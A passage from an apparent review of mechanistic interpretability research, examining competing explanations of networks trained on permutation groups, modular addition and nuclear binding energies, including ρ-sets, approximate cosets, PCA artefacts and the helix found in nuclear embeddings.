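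They also tested the account's predictions by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's inputs should stop the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing the clipping function with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron would then detect every mismatch. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect.

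Stander and colleagues argue that cosets also explain much of the evidence for the matrix algorithm. For the subgroups they observed, they prove that the number of cosets that ab and c share correlates with the diagonal total from step 3, so the logits would fit the matrix algorithm even if no network multiplied matrices.

Two teams trained the same network design on the same task and published incompatible accounts of the algorithm it learned, both supported by removal experiments. Neither team set out to demonstrate it, but their results are an example of premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that one network can fit several explanations.

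### Testing explanations with guarantees

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure in these networks that accounts for both sets of observations. They call it a ρ-set, which is a set of points that stays the same as a whole when the group's matrices move the points. For S₄, whose standard matrices are 3 × 3, the points can be the four corners of a tetrahedron, because every permutation of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues extracted a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on S₄. For S₅, the corresponding shape has five corners in four dimensions.

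In the example neuron, we can read the five values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 as the heights of the five corners along one fixed direction. The neuron compares the height of the corner reached by the first permutation with the height of the corner needed by the second. Since each corner can only land where a corner was, the input takes five values, and the permutations that share a value form a coset. The heights are also combinations of the entries of a standard matrix, which is what Chughtai and colleagues had measured. Wu and colleagues prove that an input has the ρ-set form exactly when it is constant on each coset and is a combination of such matrix entries.

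The ρ-set account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two kinds of 4 × 4 matrices, the standard kind, much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of corners. The smallest shape for the standard matrices has five corners, so it needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other kind has ten corners and needs 100.

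To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy. It first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates, for each pair of inputs, how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. It then calculates the most that the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this possible difference, the real network must also get that pair right. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, though it will be weak. Trying all the inputs gives the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful here only if it gives a good guarantee in less time.

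These are the results for 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Basis of the guarantee | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% |
| Cosets | 0% |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks with no detected departure from the account | 91.7% |

The ρ-set guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee from the coset account because it doesn't narrow down the input values enough. Many choices of values cancel when the places match, and some of those also nearly cancel when they don't. The matrix algorithm gave no useful guarantee either, because it treats the multiplication in step 2 as a black box.

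The zero for cosets does not refute Stander and colleagues. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee can fail because the program makes overly pessimistic assumptions, and every network they examined did have inputs that concentrated on cosets. They dispute how strongly the earlier interventions support the coset account, because they repeated those interventions on a network for which the account could not be true and got results in the same direction. A successful intervention is therefore weaker support for an explanation than it seems, though a failed one can count strongly against it.

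Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. In many of the others, either the direction used to measure heights varied from neuron to neuron or some pairs of corners were missing. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) nevertheless credits them with unifying the matrix and coset accounts, and reports that its own construction has essentially the same structure.

### Approximate cosets and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

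Cosets seem useless for explaining the Clock and the Pizza, because the moduli used, 59 and 113, are prime. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues get around this by loosening the definition of a coset. They base their approach on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones when the modulus has factors that share no divisor greater than 1.

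Because 91 = 7 × 13, 50 + 51 modulo 91 can be worked out from remainders modulo 7 and 13. Dividing 50 and 51 by 7 leaves remainders 1 and 2, so the answer has remainder 3. Dividing them by 13 leaves 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer has remainder 10. The numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Each list is a coset, and the only number below 91 in both is 10, which is the answer.

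McCracken and colleagues assume that each neuron is "simple", meaning that it follows waves of a single frequency. A simple neuron with shifts s and t receives cos(w(a − s)) from a and cos(w(b − t)) from b, and it contributes to the logit of candidate c in proportion to cos(w(c − s − t)). It is most active when a is near s and b is near t on its circle, and it then adds most to the logits of answers near s + t.

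The moduli 66 and 67 illustrate how such a neuron relates to cosets. At frequency 11, with no shift, it receives these inputs:

| Number | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Modulo 67 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.961 |

The neuron responds identically to all multiples of 6 modulo 66, which form a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, its responses to them are similar but not identical. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of numbers c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d, where adding d moves a number one place around the neuron's circle. (For frequency 11 modulo 67, d is 61, which is equivalent to −6.) They prove that simple neurons in the first layer activate only on approximate cosets containing the correct answer, and that later layers use combinations of such sets.

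This leads to what they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The network uses a few frequencies, and for each one it has neurons that pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer. Adding up the neurons' contributions favours the number that all these cosets contain. The description does not specify how a network combines its inputs, so both the Clock and Pizza algorithms fit it.

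### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies m a network needs if it picks them at random. They treat each frequency's contribution to the logit of candidate c as cos(w(a + b − c)), so the right answer scores m. For a margin parameter δ and a success probability ρ (unrelated to the ρ of ρ-sets), the right answer beats every rival by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

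m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 2 × 4.078 + 2 × 1.609 = 11.37 and the denominator is 3.447 − 1 = 2.447, which gives 4.65. Five frequencies are therefore enough for a 90% chance that the right answer, which scores 5, outscores every other answer by more than 0.5. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the modulus, a modulus ten times as large needs only about two more frequencies.

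The bound gives a sufficient number, but networks can work with fewer. For n = 113 and the same two parameters, it gives six, while the five networks of Nanda and colleagues used between three and five. The formula also fits the Pizza less well, because it uses the Clock's logit, which lacks the extra factor that weakens some of the Pizza's circles for certain pairs.

### Tests across designs, seeds and depth

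McCracken and colleagues trained plain networks and transformers with one to four layers, across many settings and seeds, on both prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, a single wave fitted nearly every neuron well, and the fit improved with width. In most settings, networks kept 100% accuracy when the researchers replaced their neurons with the fitted waves. For the deeper layers of transformers, the researchers had to add waves in a + b to the fit. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as the bound suggests.

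Networks with a single layer and no trainable embeddings do not fit this pattern. They learn all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding trainable embeddings or a second layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later used the shifts s and t to explain the discs and tori they found. If s = t in every neuron of a given frequency, the neurons' inputs form the Pizza's disc. If the two shifts are independent, the inputs form a torus. The disc is a projection of the torus, so the researchers regard all these networks as ways of mapping one torus to one circle. They checked this by counting holes in the shapes, using 100 seeds for each design and depth. A disc has no loop, a circle has one, and a torus has two and encloses a void. The counts mostly matched the expected disc or torus in the first layer,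 and later layers gave discs or circles.

For networks with constant and learned attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' figures support "nearly the same", the wording of one of their headings, better than the abstract's claim of a single algorithm. They compared 703 networks of each design using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. For the neurons' shifts, constant and learned attention were at most 0.034 apart, which was statistically significant but much less than the 0.289 between networks that added their embeddings and those that placed them side by side. For gradient symmetricity, which Zhong and colleagues had used to separate the Clock from the Pizza, the two kinds of attention were 0.775 apart, more than half the distance between the extremes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also mention that a few neurons in networks with learned attention carry a wave in a +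 b, the kind of term the Clock requires.

### What the abstract algorithm rules out

The claim about waves could have been false. If neurons had responded to a few memorised pairs or mixed many unrelated frequencies, replacing them with single waves would have ruined the network's accuracy.

The claim about cosets adds less, because any neuron that follows a single wave satisfies it automatically. For any fixed b, a simple neuron's input is a wave in a plus a constant, so the values of a that activate it always form one unbroken run. A run of any length, up to the whole circle, counts as an approximate coset.

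The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also looser than the name suggests. In the example with 91, the remainder modulo 7 leaves 13 possible answers and the remainder modulo 13 leaves 7, so you need both. With a prime modulus, one circle gives every number its own place, and more circles only widen the margin between the right answer and the others. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that some networks use a single frequency, though rarely. They first hypothesized that networks learn the actual theorem when the modulus has factors. They then found that networks often learned just one frequency that matched an exact coset, alongside others that did not, so they widened the hypothesis to cover both.

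*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for an odd prime modulus, neurons with random shifts and any non-zero frequencies add correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. Simple neurons are therefore enough for the task, whether or not their frequencies resemble a set of remainders. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for networks built from square waves, which jump between two values. A square wave differs from a simple neuron's wave, but it is also positive along an unbroken run, so the coset description would fit it just as easily.

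The abstract description makes some predictions that the detailed ones do not. The steps of the Clock and the Pizza apply to one circle at a time and don't predict how many circles a network will learn, whereas the bound gives an estimate for any modulus. McCracken and colleagues also report that networks trained modulo 66 tended to learn frequencies with exact cosets. The detailed descriptions, however, better predict how a particular network behaves. A Pizza reduced to one circle fails on pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other, and a Clock should not. Knowing only that a network fits the abstract algorithm is therefore not enough to predict which sums it will get wrong.

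McCracken and colleagues conjecture that cosets and approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. For permutations they rely on the work of Stander and colleagues, so their account has the same problem, which is that cosets alone did not guarantee any accuracy. They did not test the many groups between the cyclic groups of prime size and the symmetric groups.

Premise 1 therefore holds for the steps that networks carry out, but less well for the structures they use. Networks trained on a group do learn structures that belong to the group, such as waves or the corners of a shape, but which of these a given network uses depends on its seed. The networks therefore have more in common than their answers. The results are less encouraging about learning new facts about a subject, because the interpreters relied on what mathematicians already knew. Stander and colleagues could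 compare each neuron with every subgroup of S₅ only because all 156 were already known.

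## Nuclear data: a helix and the terms of a known formula

Nuclear physics, unlike the arithmetic of small groups, still has open questions. Kitouni and colleagues chose it because it has formulas to compare a network with, which describe atomic nuclei fairly well, and because those formulas leave errors that current theory does not fully explain.

### Nuclei and binding energy

A nucleus consists of protons, which have a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which have none. Both are called nucleons. The number of protons, Z, determines the chemical element, and the number of neutrons, N, can vary within an element. Their sum is the mass number, A. Iron-56, for example, has 26 protons and 30 neutrons.

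The binding energy of a nucleus is the energy needed to pull it apart into separate protons and neutrons (nucleons). For iron-56 it is about 492.3 MeV (million electronvolts), or 8.8 MeV per nucleon. In principle, the theory of the strong nuclear force determines it for every nucleus. But *NuCLR* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) points out that the calculation is intractable for all but the smallest few nuclei, so physicists use approximate models. They would like the models' errors to be below 100 keV (0.1 MeV), partly to work out how stars made the heavy elements.

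Two regularities matter for what follows, pairing and shell structure. The Pauli exclusion principle prevents two identical nucleons from occupying the same quantum state, but two protons or two neutrons can share an energy level if their spins are opposite. This pairing makes nuclei with even numbers of protons and neutrons a little more tightly bound. Energy levels also come in groups called shells, and a nucleus whose outermost shell is full is especially stable. Shells fill at the magic numbers, which are 2, 8, 20, 28, 50 and 82 for protons or neutrons, and 126 for neutrons.

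### The mass formula

The semi-empirical mass formula, which Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker published in 1935, treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid:

E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ

Physicists fit the coefficients to measurements, and different fits give slightly different values. With one typical textbook set, the formula gives the following result for iron-56:

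| Term | Reason for it | Iron-56 (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume: 15.8 A | Each nucleon binds to its neighbours | +884.8 |
| Surface: 18.3 A^(2/3) | Nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbours | −267.9 |
| Coulomb: 0.714 Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) | Protons repel each other | −121.3 |
| Asymmetry: 23.2 (N − Z)²/A | Unequal numbers force some nucleons into higher levels | −6.6 |
| Pairing: 12/√A | Paired nucleons bind more tightly | +1.6 |
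| **Total** | | **490.6** |

The total is 1.7 MeV below the measured value. The pairing term is positive when Z and N are both even, negative when both are odd, and zero otherwise.

The formula has no term for shells, so it is inaccurate near the magic numbers. One correction adds a multiple of P and a multiple of P², where P = ν_Z ν_N/(ν_Z + ν_N), and ν_Z and ν_N are the distances from Z and N to their nearest magic numbers. Iron-56 has 26 protons and 30 neutrons, each two away from the magic number 28, so P = 2 × 2/(2 + 2) = 1. P is 9.3 for a nucleus with 66 protons and 104 neutrons, both halfway between magic numbers.

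### The 2023 model and its successor

NuCLR (Nuclear Co-Learned Representations) is a network with about 11.9 million weights. It takes three embeddings as input, one each for Z, N and the quantity to be predicted. As in modular addition, nothing in the input indicates that 27 protons is one more than 26, or that 26 is even. Kitouni and colleagues trained it on several quantities at once, including binding energy, the radius of the nucleus's electric charge, and the energy needed to remove one neutron or proton (a separation energy).

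The binding energy of a nucleus equals the binding energy of the nucleus with one fewer neutron plus the energy needed to remove the last neutron (the separation energy). A network trained on both numbers can add them to get the answer without learning any physics. So when they held back a nucleus for testing, they also removed the separation energies of its neighbours from the training data. NuCLR's root-mean-square error for binding energy was 130 keV, compared with about 300 keV for the best formula-based model they cite and 140 keV for an earlier machine-learning model that used the formula-based model's predictions as inputs.

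They also applied PCA to the neutron embeddings. Early in training, even and odd numbers separated, and the numbers formed chains with gaps between them. The chains of even numbers ended at magic numbers. By the end of training, the chains had become spirals, with one turn for each shell. The researchers did not explain the spirals. In *Reverse-engineering a Transformer Trained on Nuclear Physics*, Kitouni described a project to work out the network's whole algorithm.

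For binding energy, NuCLR learned to predict the error of the 1935 mass formula rather than the energy itself. When it predicted the energy directly, its final predictions and embeddings were similar, but the shells emerged less clearly early in training. Subtracting the formula removes most of the smooth trend, so shell effects make up a large part of what remains. The magic numbers are also visible without any network, in a plot of the formula's errors in Kitouni and colleagues' 2024 paper.

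That paper covers 3,363 nuclei, with Z from 1 to 118 and N from 0 to 178. The networks predicted up to ten quantities: the binding energy, the charge radius, six separation and decay energies, and Z and N themselves. Predicting Z and N was a form of regularisation, meant to help the network generalise. The networks were small transformers with fixed attention, which gave the three embeddings equal weight for every input, much like the network Zhong and colleagues used to find the Pizza.

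### A helix in the embeddings

In a network trained on all the quantities, the first three principal components of the proton embeddings formed a helix, with the proton numbers in order along its length. The neutron embeddings did the same.

To see how the network uses this shape, Kitouni and colleagues applied a method they call latent space topography. They moved a point across the plane of two principal components, held the other components at their averages, and recorded the predicted binding energy at each position. The prediction rose steadily along the first component, which follows the axis of the helix. This fits the volume term, which grows with the number of nucleons, A.

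The bends in the helix need a different explanation. If we fix the number of neutrons and add protons, the binding energy per nucleon rises to a peak and then falls. The mass formula, with the coefficients above, gives these values for 30 neutrons:

| Protons | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding energy per nucleon (MeV) | 8.68 | 8.77 | 8.76 | 8.67 | 8.51 |

The peak moves to a higher number of protons as the number of neutrons, N, increases. Kitouni and colleagues argue that each value of N therefore needs a continuous strip of proton embeddings with the most stable nucleus somewhere inside it. A helix is a stack of circles joined end to end, so it provides all these strips in one continuous curve.

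They tested this by changing the helix. They fitted the curve

r(t) = R[cos(2πft + φ) u + sin(2πft + φ) v] + P a t + r₀

to the embeddings. (Here P is a length and has nothing to do with the shell correction.) The vector a points along the axis, while u and v are at right angles to it and to each other. R is the radius, f the number of turns per unit of t, φ the starting angle and r₀ the origin. They then altered one quantity at a time and ran the changed embeddings through the network.

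| Change to the helix | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|
| Length 20% greater | Roughly constant upward shift, relative to A |
| Length 20% smaller | Roughly constant downward shift, relative to A |
| Radius 50% greater | The arcs around each peak become sharper |
| Radius 50% smaller | The arcs become flatter |
| Frequency doubled | Two arcs appear where there was one |

These interventions are better evidence that the network uses the shape than a plot would be, but they are less precise evidence of what the shape means. Kitouni and colleagues hypothesize that the radius is linked to the asymmetry term, a parabola in N − Z. No single term corresponds to the frequency. They fitted only the part that looked most like a helix, and for their clearest example they used 25 to 80 protons and 40 to 120 neutrons so that the radius could stay constant.

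That example came from a network trained on the mass formula's output instead of measurements. Its helix was cleaner than the one learned from real data. The mass formula does not include shells, so a helix alone does not show that a network has learned the shell model. The helix appears to come from the smooth part of the binding energy.

The paper claims in its conclusion to give "a full description of the algorithms" that the network uses to predict binding energy, but states in its appendix on the helix that the full picture is not completely clear yet. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better, because stretching and widening the helix shows how the output responds but not how the layers in between compute it.

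### How PCA produces waves

The helix might be a product of phantom oscillations, which are waves that PCA can find in data that contain none. Maxwell Shinn described them in a 2023 paper. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on his work, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that smooth change over time or space is enough to cause them. Many datasets change smoothly, so very different ones can have similar principal components.

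The reason is mathematical. If a sequence of points is spaced about evenly along a path, points 1 and 2 are about as similar as points 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. A table of the similarities between every pair of points then has roughly the same value all the way along each diagonal. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a blog post (hardmath123, 2020), shows that PCA on such a table must return waves, whatever the points represent.

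Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out an extreme case. A random walk takes each step in a random direction, so it has no rhythm at all. They proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position on component k after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). That component explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance:

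| Component | Cycles over the whole walk | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 1½ | 7% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% |

The random walk therefore looks low-dimensional and wavy. If it also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the later ones behave as before. In three dimensions, such a walk would bend around a straight trend, which is worryingly similar to a piece of a helix.

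The same could have happened with the embeddings. They start in no order, but because binding energy changes gradually with N, training can reduce its error by moving the embeddings of neighbouring numbers close together. Once they lie along a smooth path, PCA will tend to produce waves. On this reading, the network would have learned a real order, but the waves would not be evidence of any further structure.

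Kitouni and colleagues reply that in phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. The separation of even and odd numbers does not fit this pattern.

Comparison with a random walk provides a good defence of the even-odd separation. A pattern that changes sign at every step is the fastest wave possible, so in a random walk it would be the last component. With 178 steps, it would explain less than 0.002% of the variance. In the proton embeddings, it appeared in the third component. Smoothness cannot explain the separation, because a smooth sequence would put proton numbers 26 and 27 close together, and the network moved them apart.

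The reply is weaker for the helix. A true helix needs two components that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, whereas the components of a random walk all have different frequencies. The two would be easy to tell apart over many turns, but a single turn is much harder to distinguish from a bend. Kitouni and colleagues describe the helix with doubled frequency as going around twice, which implies that the fitted original goes around about once. They do not report a direct test, which would be to apply PCA to artificial smooth sequences with the same spacing and see how often something like a helix appears.

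The interventions also do not show whether the wave shape has a physical meaning. If the embeddings lie on a smooth path and the network uses them, distorting the path along its main components will change the output smoothly either way.

### Order and parity as signs of generalisation

If the patterns reflect something true about nuclei, they should be stronger in networks that predict unseen nuclei well. Kitouni and colleagues tested this by training networks on 10% to 90% of the data, with three seeds for each share. All the networks fitted their training data to within tens of keV, so any difference between them had to show in the validation error, the error on nuclei held back from training.

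Their first measure, orderedness, concerns the positions of the embeddings on the first principal component:

orderedness = (number of steps from i to i + 1 at which the position increases) / M,

where M is the number of embeddings. If five successive numbers have positions −4, −1, −2, 1 and 5, three of the four steps go up, so orderedness is 3/5 = 0.6. Perfect order gives (M − 1)/M, which is close to 1 when M is large, and random positions give about one half. (The order can also run the other way, because the direction of a principal component is arbitrary.)

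The second measure compares the average distance d between embeddings of different parity, meaning one even and one odd, with the average distance between embeddings of the same parity:

R_P = 2 d(even, odd) / [d(even, even) + d(odd, odd)].

If parity makes no difference, R_P is about 1. If even and odd numbers are 3 units apart on average and numbers of the same parity are 2 units apart, R_P is 6/4 = 1.5. Unlike orderedness, this measure does not depend on choosing a principal component.

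Validation error was lower in networks with more ordered embeddings and in those with a clearer even-odd separation. Orderedness did not correlate with training error, presumably because a network can memorise its examples with the embeddings in any order.

However, the amount of training data confounds this trend. Each point in the published plots groups the networks trained on the same share of the data. A network with more data will generalise better anyway, and it also gets more evidence about which numbers behave alike. The plots therefore do not establish that, if two networks are trained on the same amount of data, the more orderly one will generalise better, and they cannot show that order causes the improvement.

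The data may also favour an ordered representation. Some of the values are estimates, which physicists made by extending trends from neighbouring nuclei, and Kitouni and colleagues included these in their error figures. Extending trends produces smooth values, so a network that treats neighbouring numbers alike has an advantage in predicting them. This cannot explain the even-odd separation, for the same reason that PCA cannot.

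### Matching components to physics terms

The most ambitious claim concerns the last layer before the output. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so each principal component of the layer adds its own part to the prediction. The mass formula is also a sum of terms, which makes it reasonable to compare those terms with the components.

Kitouni and colleagues treated each component and each term from physics as a list with one number per nucleus. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists, divided by the product of their lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if they are at right angles.

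They discuss three components. The first increases with both Z and N, like the volume term. The seventh alternates with the parity of Z and N, like the pairing term. The fifth has a staircase pattern that no term of the mass formula predicts but that resembles the shell correction. They conclude from this that they "(re)discovered" the liquid drop model and found hints of the shell model.

The three matches are not equally convincing. The volume match means little, because several terms of the formula follow almost the same pattern. If mass numbers are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the cosine similarity between A (the volume term) and A^(2/3) (the surface term) is 0.99, so any component that grows with the size of the nucleus will match the surface term nearly as well as the volume term. The first component does show that the network has learned the main trend, but any accurate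 predictor must do that.

PCA could not have recovered the terms one by one in any case. Its components are uncorrelated, while the volume and surface terms are almost perfectly correlated. Even if the network computed the mass formula exactly as von Weizsäcker wrote it, PCA would merge these two terms into one component and put the small differences between them in later components. None of the three matches involves the surface, Coulomb or asymmetry terms, so "(re)discovered" is too strong for the liquid drop model.

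The pairing match is the best of the three. Its checkerboard of even and odd numbers is distinctive, a smooth trend would not produce it, and the embeddings also separate even numbers from odd ones. The shell match is second. The shell correction changes direction at particular numbers, which a smooth trend would not do, but the evidence for the match is a resemblance between two pictures and a similarity score.

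Kitouni and colleagues do not report a chance baseline for these scores, so readers can't tell how surprising a given score is. They compared many components with the five terms of the formula and with several refinements of it, then showed a few visually compelling pairs. With enough comparisons, some pairs will look alike by luck. They could have estimated how often this happens by repeating the search on an untrained network, or by matching the components against made-up patterns of similar smoothness.

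They also knew what to look for. When the staircase matched nothing in the mass formula, they could turn to shell theory, for which Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen had received a Nobel Prize in 1963. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, they were working as auditors, who check a model against known facts. A physicist without shell theory could still have read off the specific numbers where the gaps in NuCLR's early chains fall and tried to explain them. But we can't learn from this case how often such an attempt would succeed, because the explanation was already known.

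Kitouni and colleagues did not look for the volume, pairing or shell pattern in any single neuron, so these matches can support neuron-level interpretability only in the loose sense.

### A formula from the components

A more practical way to learn from the network is to turn its components into a formula that works without it. Kitouni and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits the numbers. They searched for formulas that reproduce components of the last layer from Z and N, and then fitted a weighted sum of these to the measured binding energies. With only the first and third components, they obtained, in keV,

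E = 88,062.52 × (0.09 − 10⁻⁶Z²) × [A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] − 171,331.53 × 0.97^N + 95,815.44.

Its root-mean-square error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the mass formula on the same data. Running the search directly on the binding energies, without the network's components, gave considerably worse results for the same number of adjustable constants. This is the best evidence in the paper that the representation is useful beyond prediction, since the components apparently split the problem into parts that are easier to describe.

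Parts of the formula have a recognisable physical meaning. The product of the first constants, about 7,900 keV per nucleon, acts as a volume term, and the −Z² reduces it for nuclei with many protons, roughly as electric repulsion does. But the sine and the power of 0.97 have no obvious physical meaning, and the formula does not depend on whether Z or N is even. Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that it is less interpretable than the mass formula.

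For iron-56, the new formula gives 487.3 MeV, which is 5.0 MeV below the measured value. The mass formula with the textbook coefficients was 1.7 MeV below. One nucleus is not enough to judge average error, but the result is a reason to check how strong the comparison is. In their 2023 paper, Kitouni and colleagues put the mass formula's error at about 3 MeV, which is lower than the new formula's 4.6 MeV. The two papers may have used different nuclei or different coefficients. The 2024 paper also does not state whether the mass formula's coefficients were refitted to the same data, as the new formula's weights were. If they were not, the new formula's advantage could shrink or disappear after refitting.

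Even on the published figures, the formula's error of 4,600 keV is about 35 times NuCLR's, so the formula doesn't capture what makes these networks precise.

Others have since built readable structure into the network from the start. *Physics-structured cooperative neural network for baseline-free nuclear mass modeling* (2026) adds a smooth branch to three correction branches, one of which takes parity as input and handles pairing. *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2026) presents a model whose prediction is always a weighted sum of chosen symmetry quantities, and the network learns only the weights. These models are easier to read because people decided in advance what their parts would mean, so they do not show whether an ordinary network arrives at such parts by itself, which the 2024 study was designed to test.

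### What changes with the settings

Kitouni and colleagues report evidence that some of their patterns depend on how they trained the networks. They tried weight decay values from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² and used the strongest for their main pictures. When they trained without weight decay, the helix disappeared, but the embeddings still formed a continuous curve and the error on unseen nuclei was "somewhat comparable". This happened with different seeds too.

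They attribute the helix to weight decay, which favours curves that stay close to zero. Suppose 100 embeddings have to be spaced one unit apart. On a straight line centred on zero, their average squared distance from zero is 833. On a circle with a circumference of 100 it is 253, so the circle keeps the same spacing between neighbours with much smaller weights. A helix has the same advantage and can also represent a steady trend along its axis.

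This result eases the worry about PCA, although Kitouni and colleagues do not make this argument. The network without weight decay also had a continuous curve, and PCA did not turn that curve into a helix, so the helix in the other networks is probably a real feature of their embeddings. But the training produced that feature, and a network can predict about as well without it. It would have been wrong to conclude from the first pictures that nuclei are somehow helical.

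Kitouni and colleagues also found that learned attention gave a qualitatively different solution from fixed attention, as Zhong and colleagues had found for modular addition. Kitouni's group concentrated on fixed attention partly because its embeddings were easier to interpret. This is a sensible choice for a first study, but the published patterns may be less clear or absent in models with other designs.

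The patterns also depended on the quantity the network predicted. Networks trained on a single quantity developed a helix only if that quantity was binding energy. The even-odd separation was most pronounced with separation energies, and some ordering appeared in many cases. Networks that only had to return Z and N showed little of interest.

Unlike the effect of weight decay, this dependence supports the idea that the patterns come from the physics. In the mass formula, pairing contributes only 1.6 MeV of iron-56's 490.6 MeV binding energy. But removing a neutron takes 12.1 MeV from iron-56 and 8.2 MeV from iron-57, and pairing accounts for 3.2 MeV of that 3.9 MeV difference. Distinguishing even numbers from odd ones therefore helps a network predict separation energies far more than binding energies, and even and odd numbers were most clearly separated in the network that predicted separation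 energies.

With half of the data held back, networks trained on all the quantities together also predicted each one better than networks trained on it alone. Kitouni and colleagues take this as a sign of better representations. They may be right, but the 2024 paper does not mention removing the separation energies of neighbouring nuclei, as they had done for NuCLR, so some of the improvement could come from calculating held-back values as sums of known ones.

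The even-odd separation holds up best. It cannot come from smoothness or from PCA itself, it appears in both the embeddings and the last layer, and it corresponds to an effect physicists had independently established. The ordering of the numbers also holds up, since it persists as a continuous curve without weight decay and appears even when Z and N are not among the prediction targets. The staircase needs a baseline before anyone can be confident about it. The helix is useful for understanding the networks that have one, but its roundness is not a fact about nuclei. *The DNA of nuclear models* (Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams, 2025) later explained why a related network forms a double helix.

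## Nuclear masses: explaining the helix and recovering a rule from 1969

Trifinopoulos and Williams, two of the physicists behind the earlier nuclear networks, joined Richardson to find out why the helix forms and what makes the networks accurate. Richardson and colleagues point out that predictions are only useful for nuclei nobody has measured, where it is hard to judge how far to trust a black box. Understanding why a network's predictions work for known nuclei would give physicists some basis for that judgement.

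### A network trained on binding energy alone

The new network predicts only binding energy. It stores an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each proton number Z and each neutron number N. It joins the two embeddings end to end and passes them through an ordinary layer, then through two residual blocks, which add their results to their own inputs. The network doesn't use attention. Weight decay applies to the embeddings and the other weights, at ten times the strength Kitouni and colleagues used for their main pictures in 2024.

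Projected onto the first three principal components, the proton embeddings form one helix and the neutron embeddings form another, with nearly parallel axes. Richardson and colleagues drew a line from each proton number to the neutron number of that element's most stable nucleus. These lines join the two helices like the bonds between the strands of DNA, which gave the paper its title, *The DNA of nuclear models*.

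### Why one axis counts nucleons

The largest term of the mass formula is the volume term, a_V A, where A = Z + N. A network can calculate it with little computation by placing each proton number Z at a distance βZ along an axis and each neutron number N at βN, then adding the two distances. A later weight w converts the sum into energy, so wβ must equal a_V.

Weight decay pulls both β and w towards zero, but their product is fixed, so one can shrink only if the other grows. In the simplest case, with a single weight w, the penalty is proportional to

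β²s + a_V²/β²,

where s is the sum of the squares of all the proton and neutron numbers. It is smallest when β² = a_V/√s. If Z runs from 12 to 118 and N from 12 to 178, s is about 2.4 million. With a_V = 15.8 MeV, that gives β ≈ 0.10 and w ≈ 157. A real network spreads the conversion over many weights, so its values will differ, but the same trade-off sets them. The strength of weight decay multiplies both parts of the penalty, so in this simple case it has no effect on the best β.

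### Why the embeddings curl

Nothing in the mass formula oscillates, but Richardson and colleagues trace the circular part of the helix to the formula's asymmetry term, a_A (N − Z)²/A. Adding one proton and one neutron leaves N − Z unchanged and moves both points the same distance along the axis. A network can therefore reuse one pattern for N − Z along the whole axis, which takes much less weight than storing a value for every pair. If the pattern is a circle, repeating it along the axis produces a helix.

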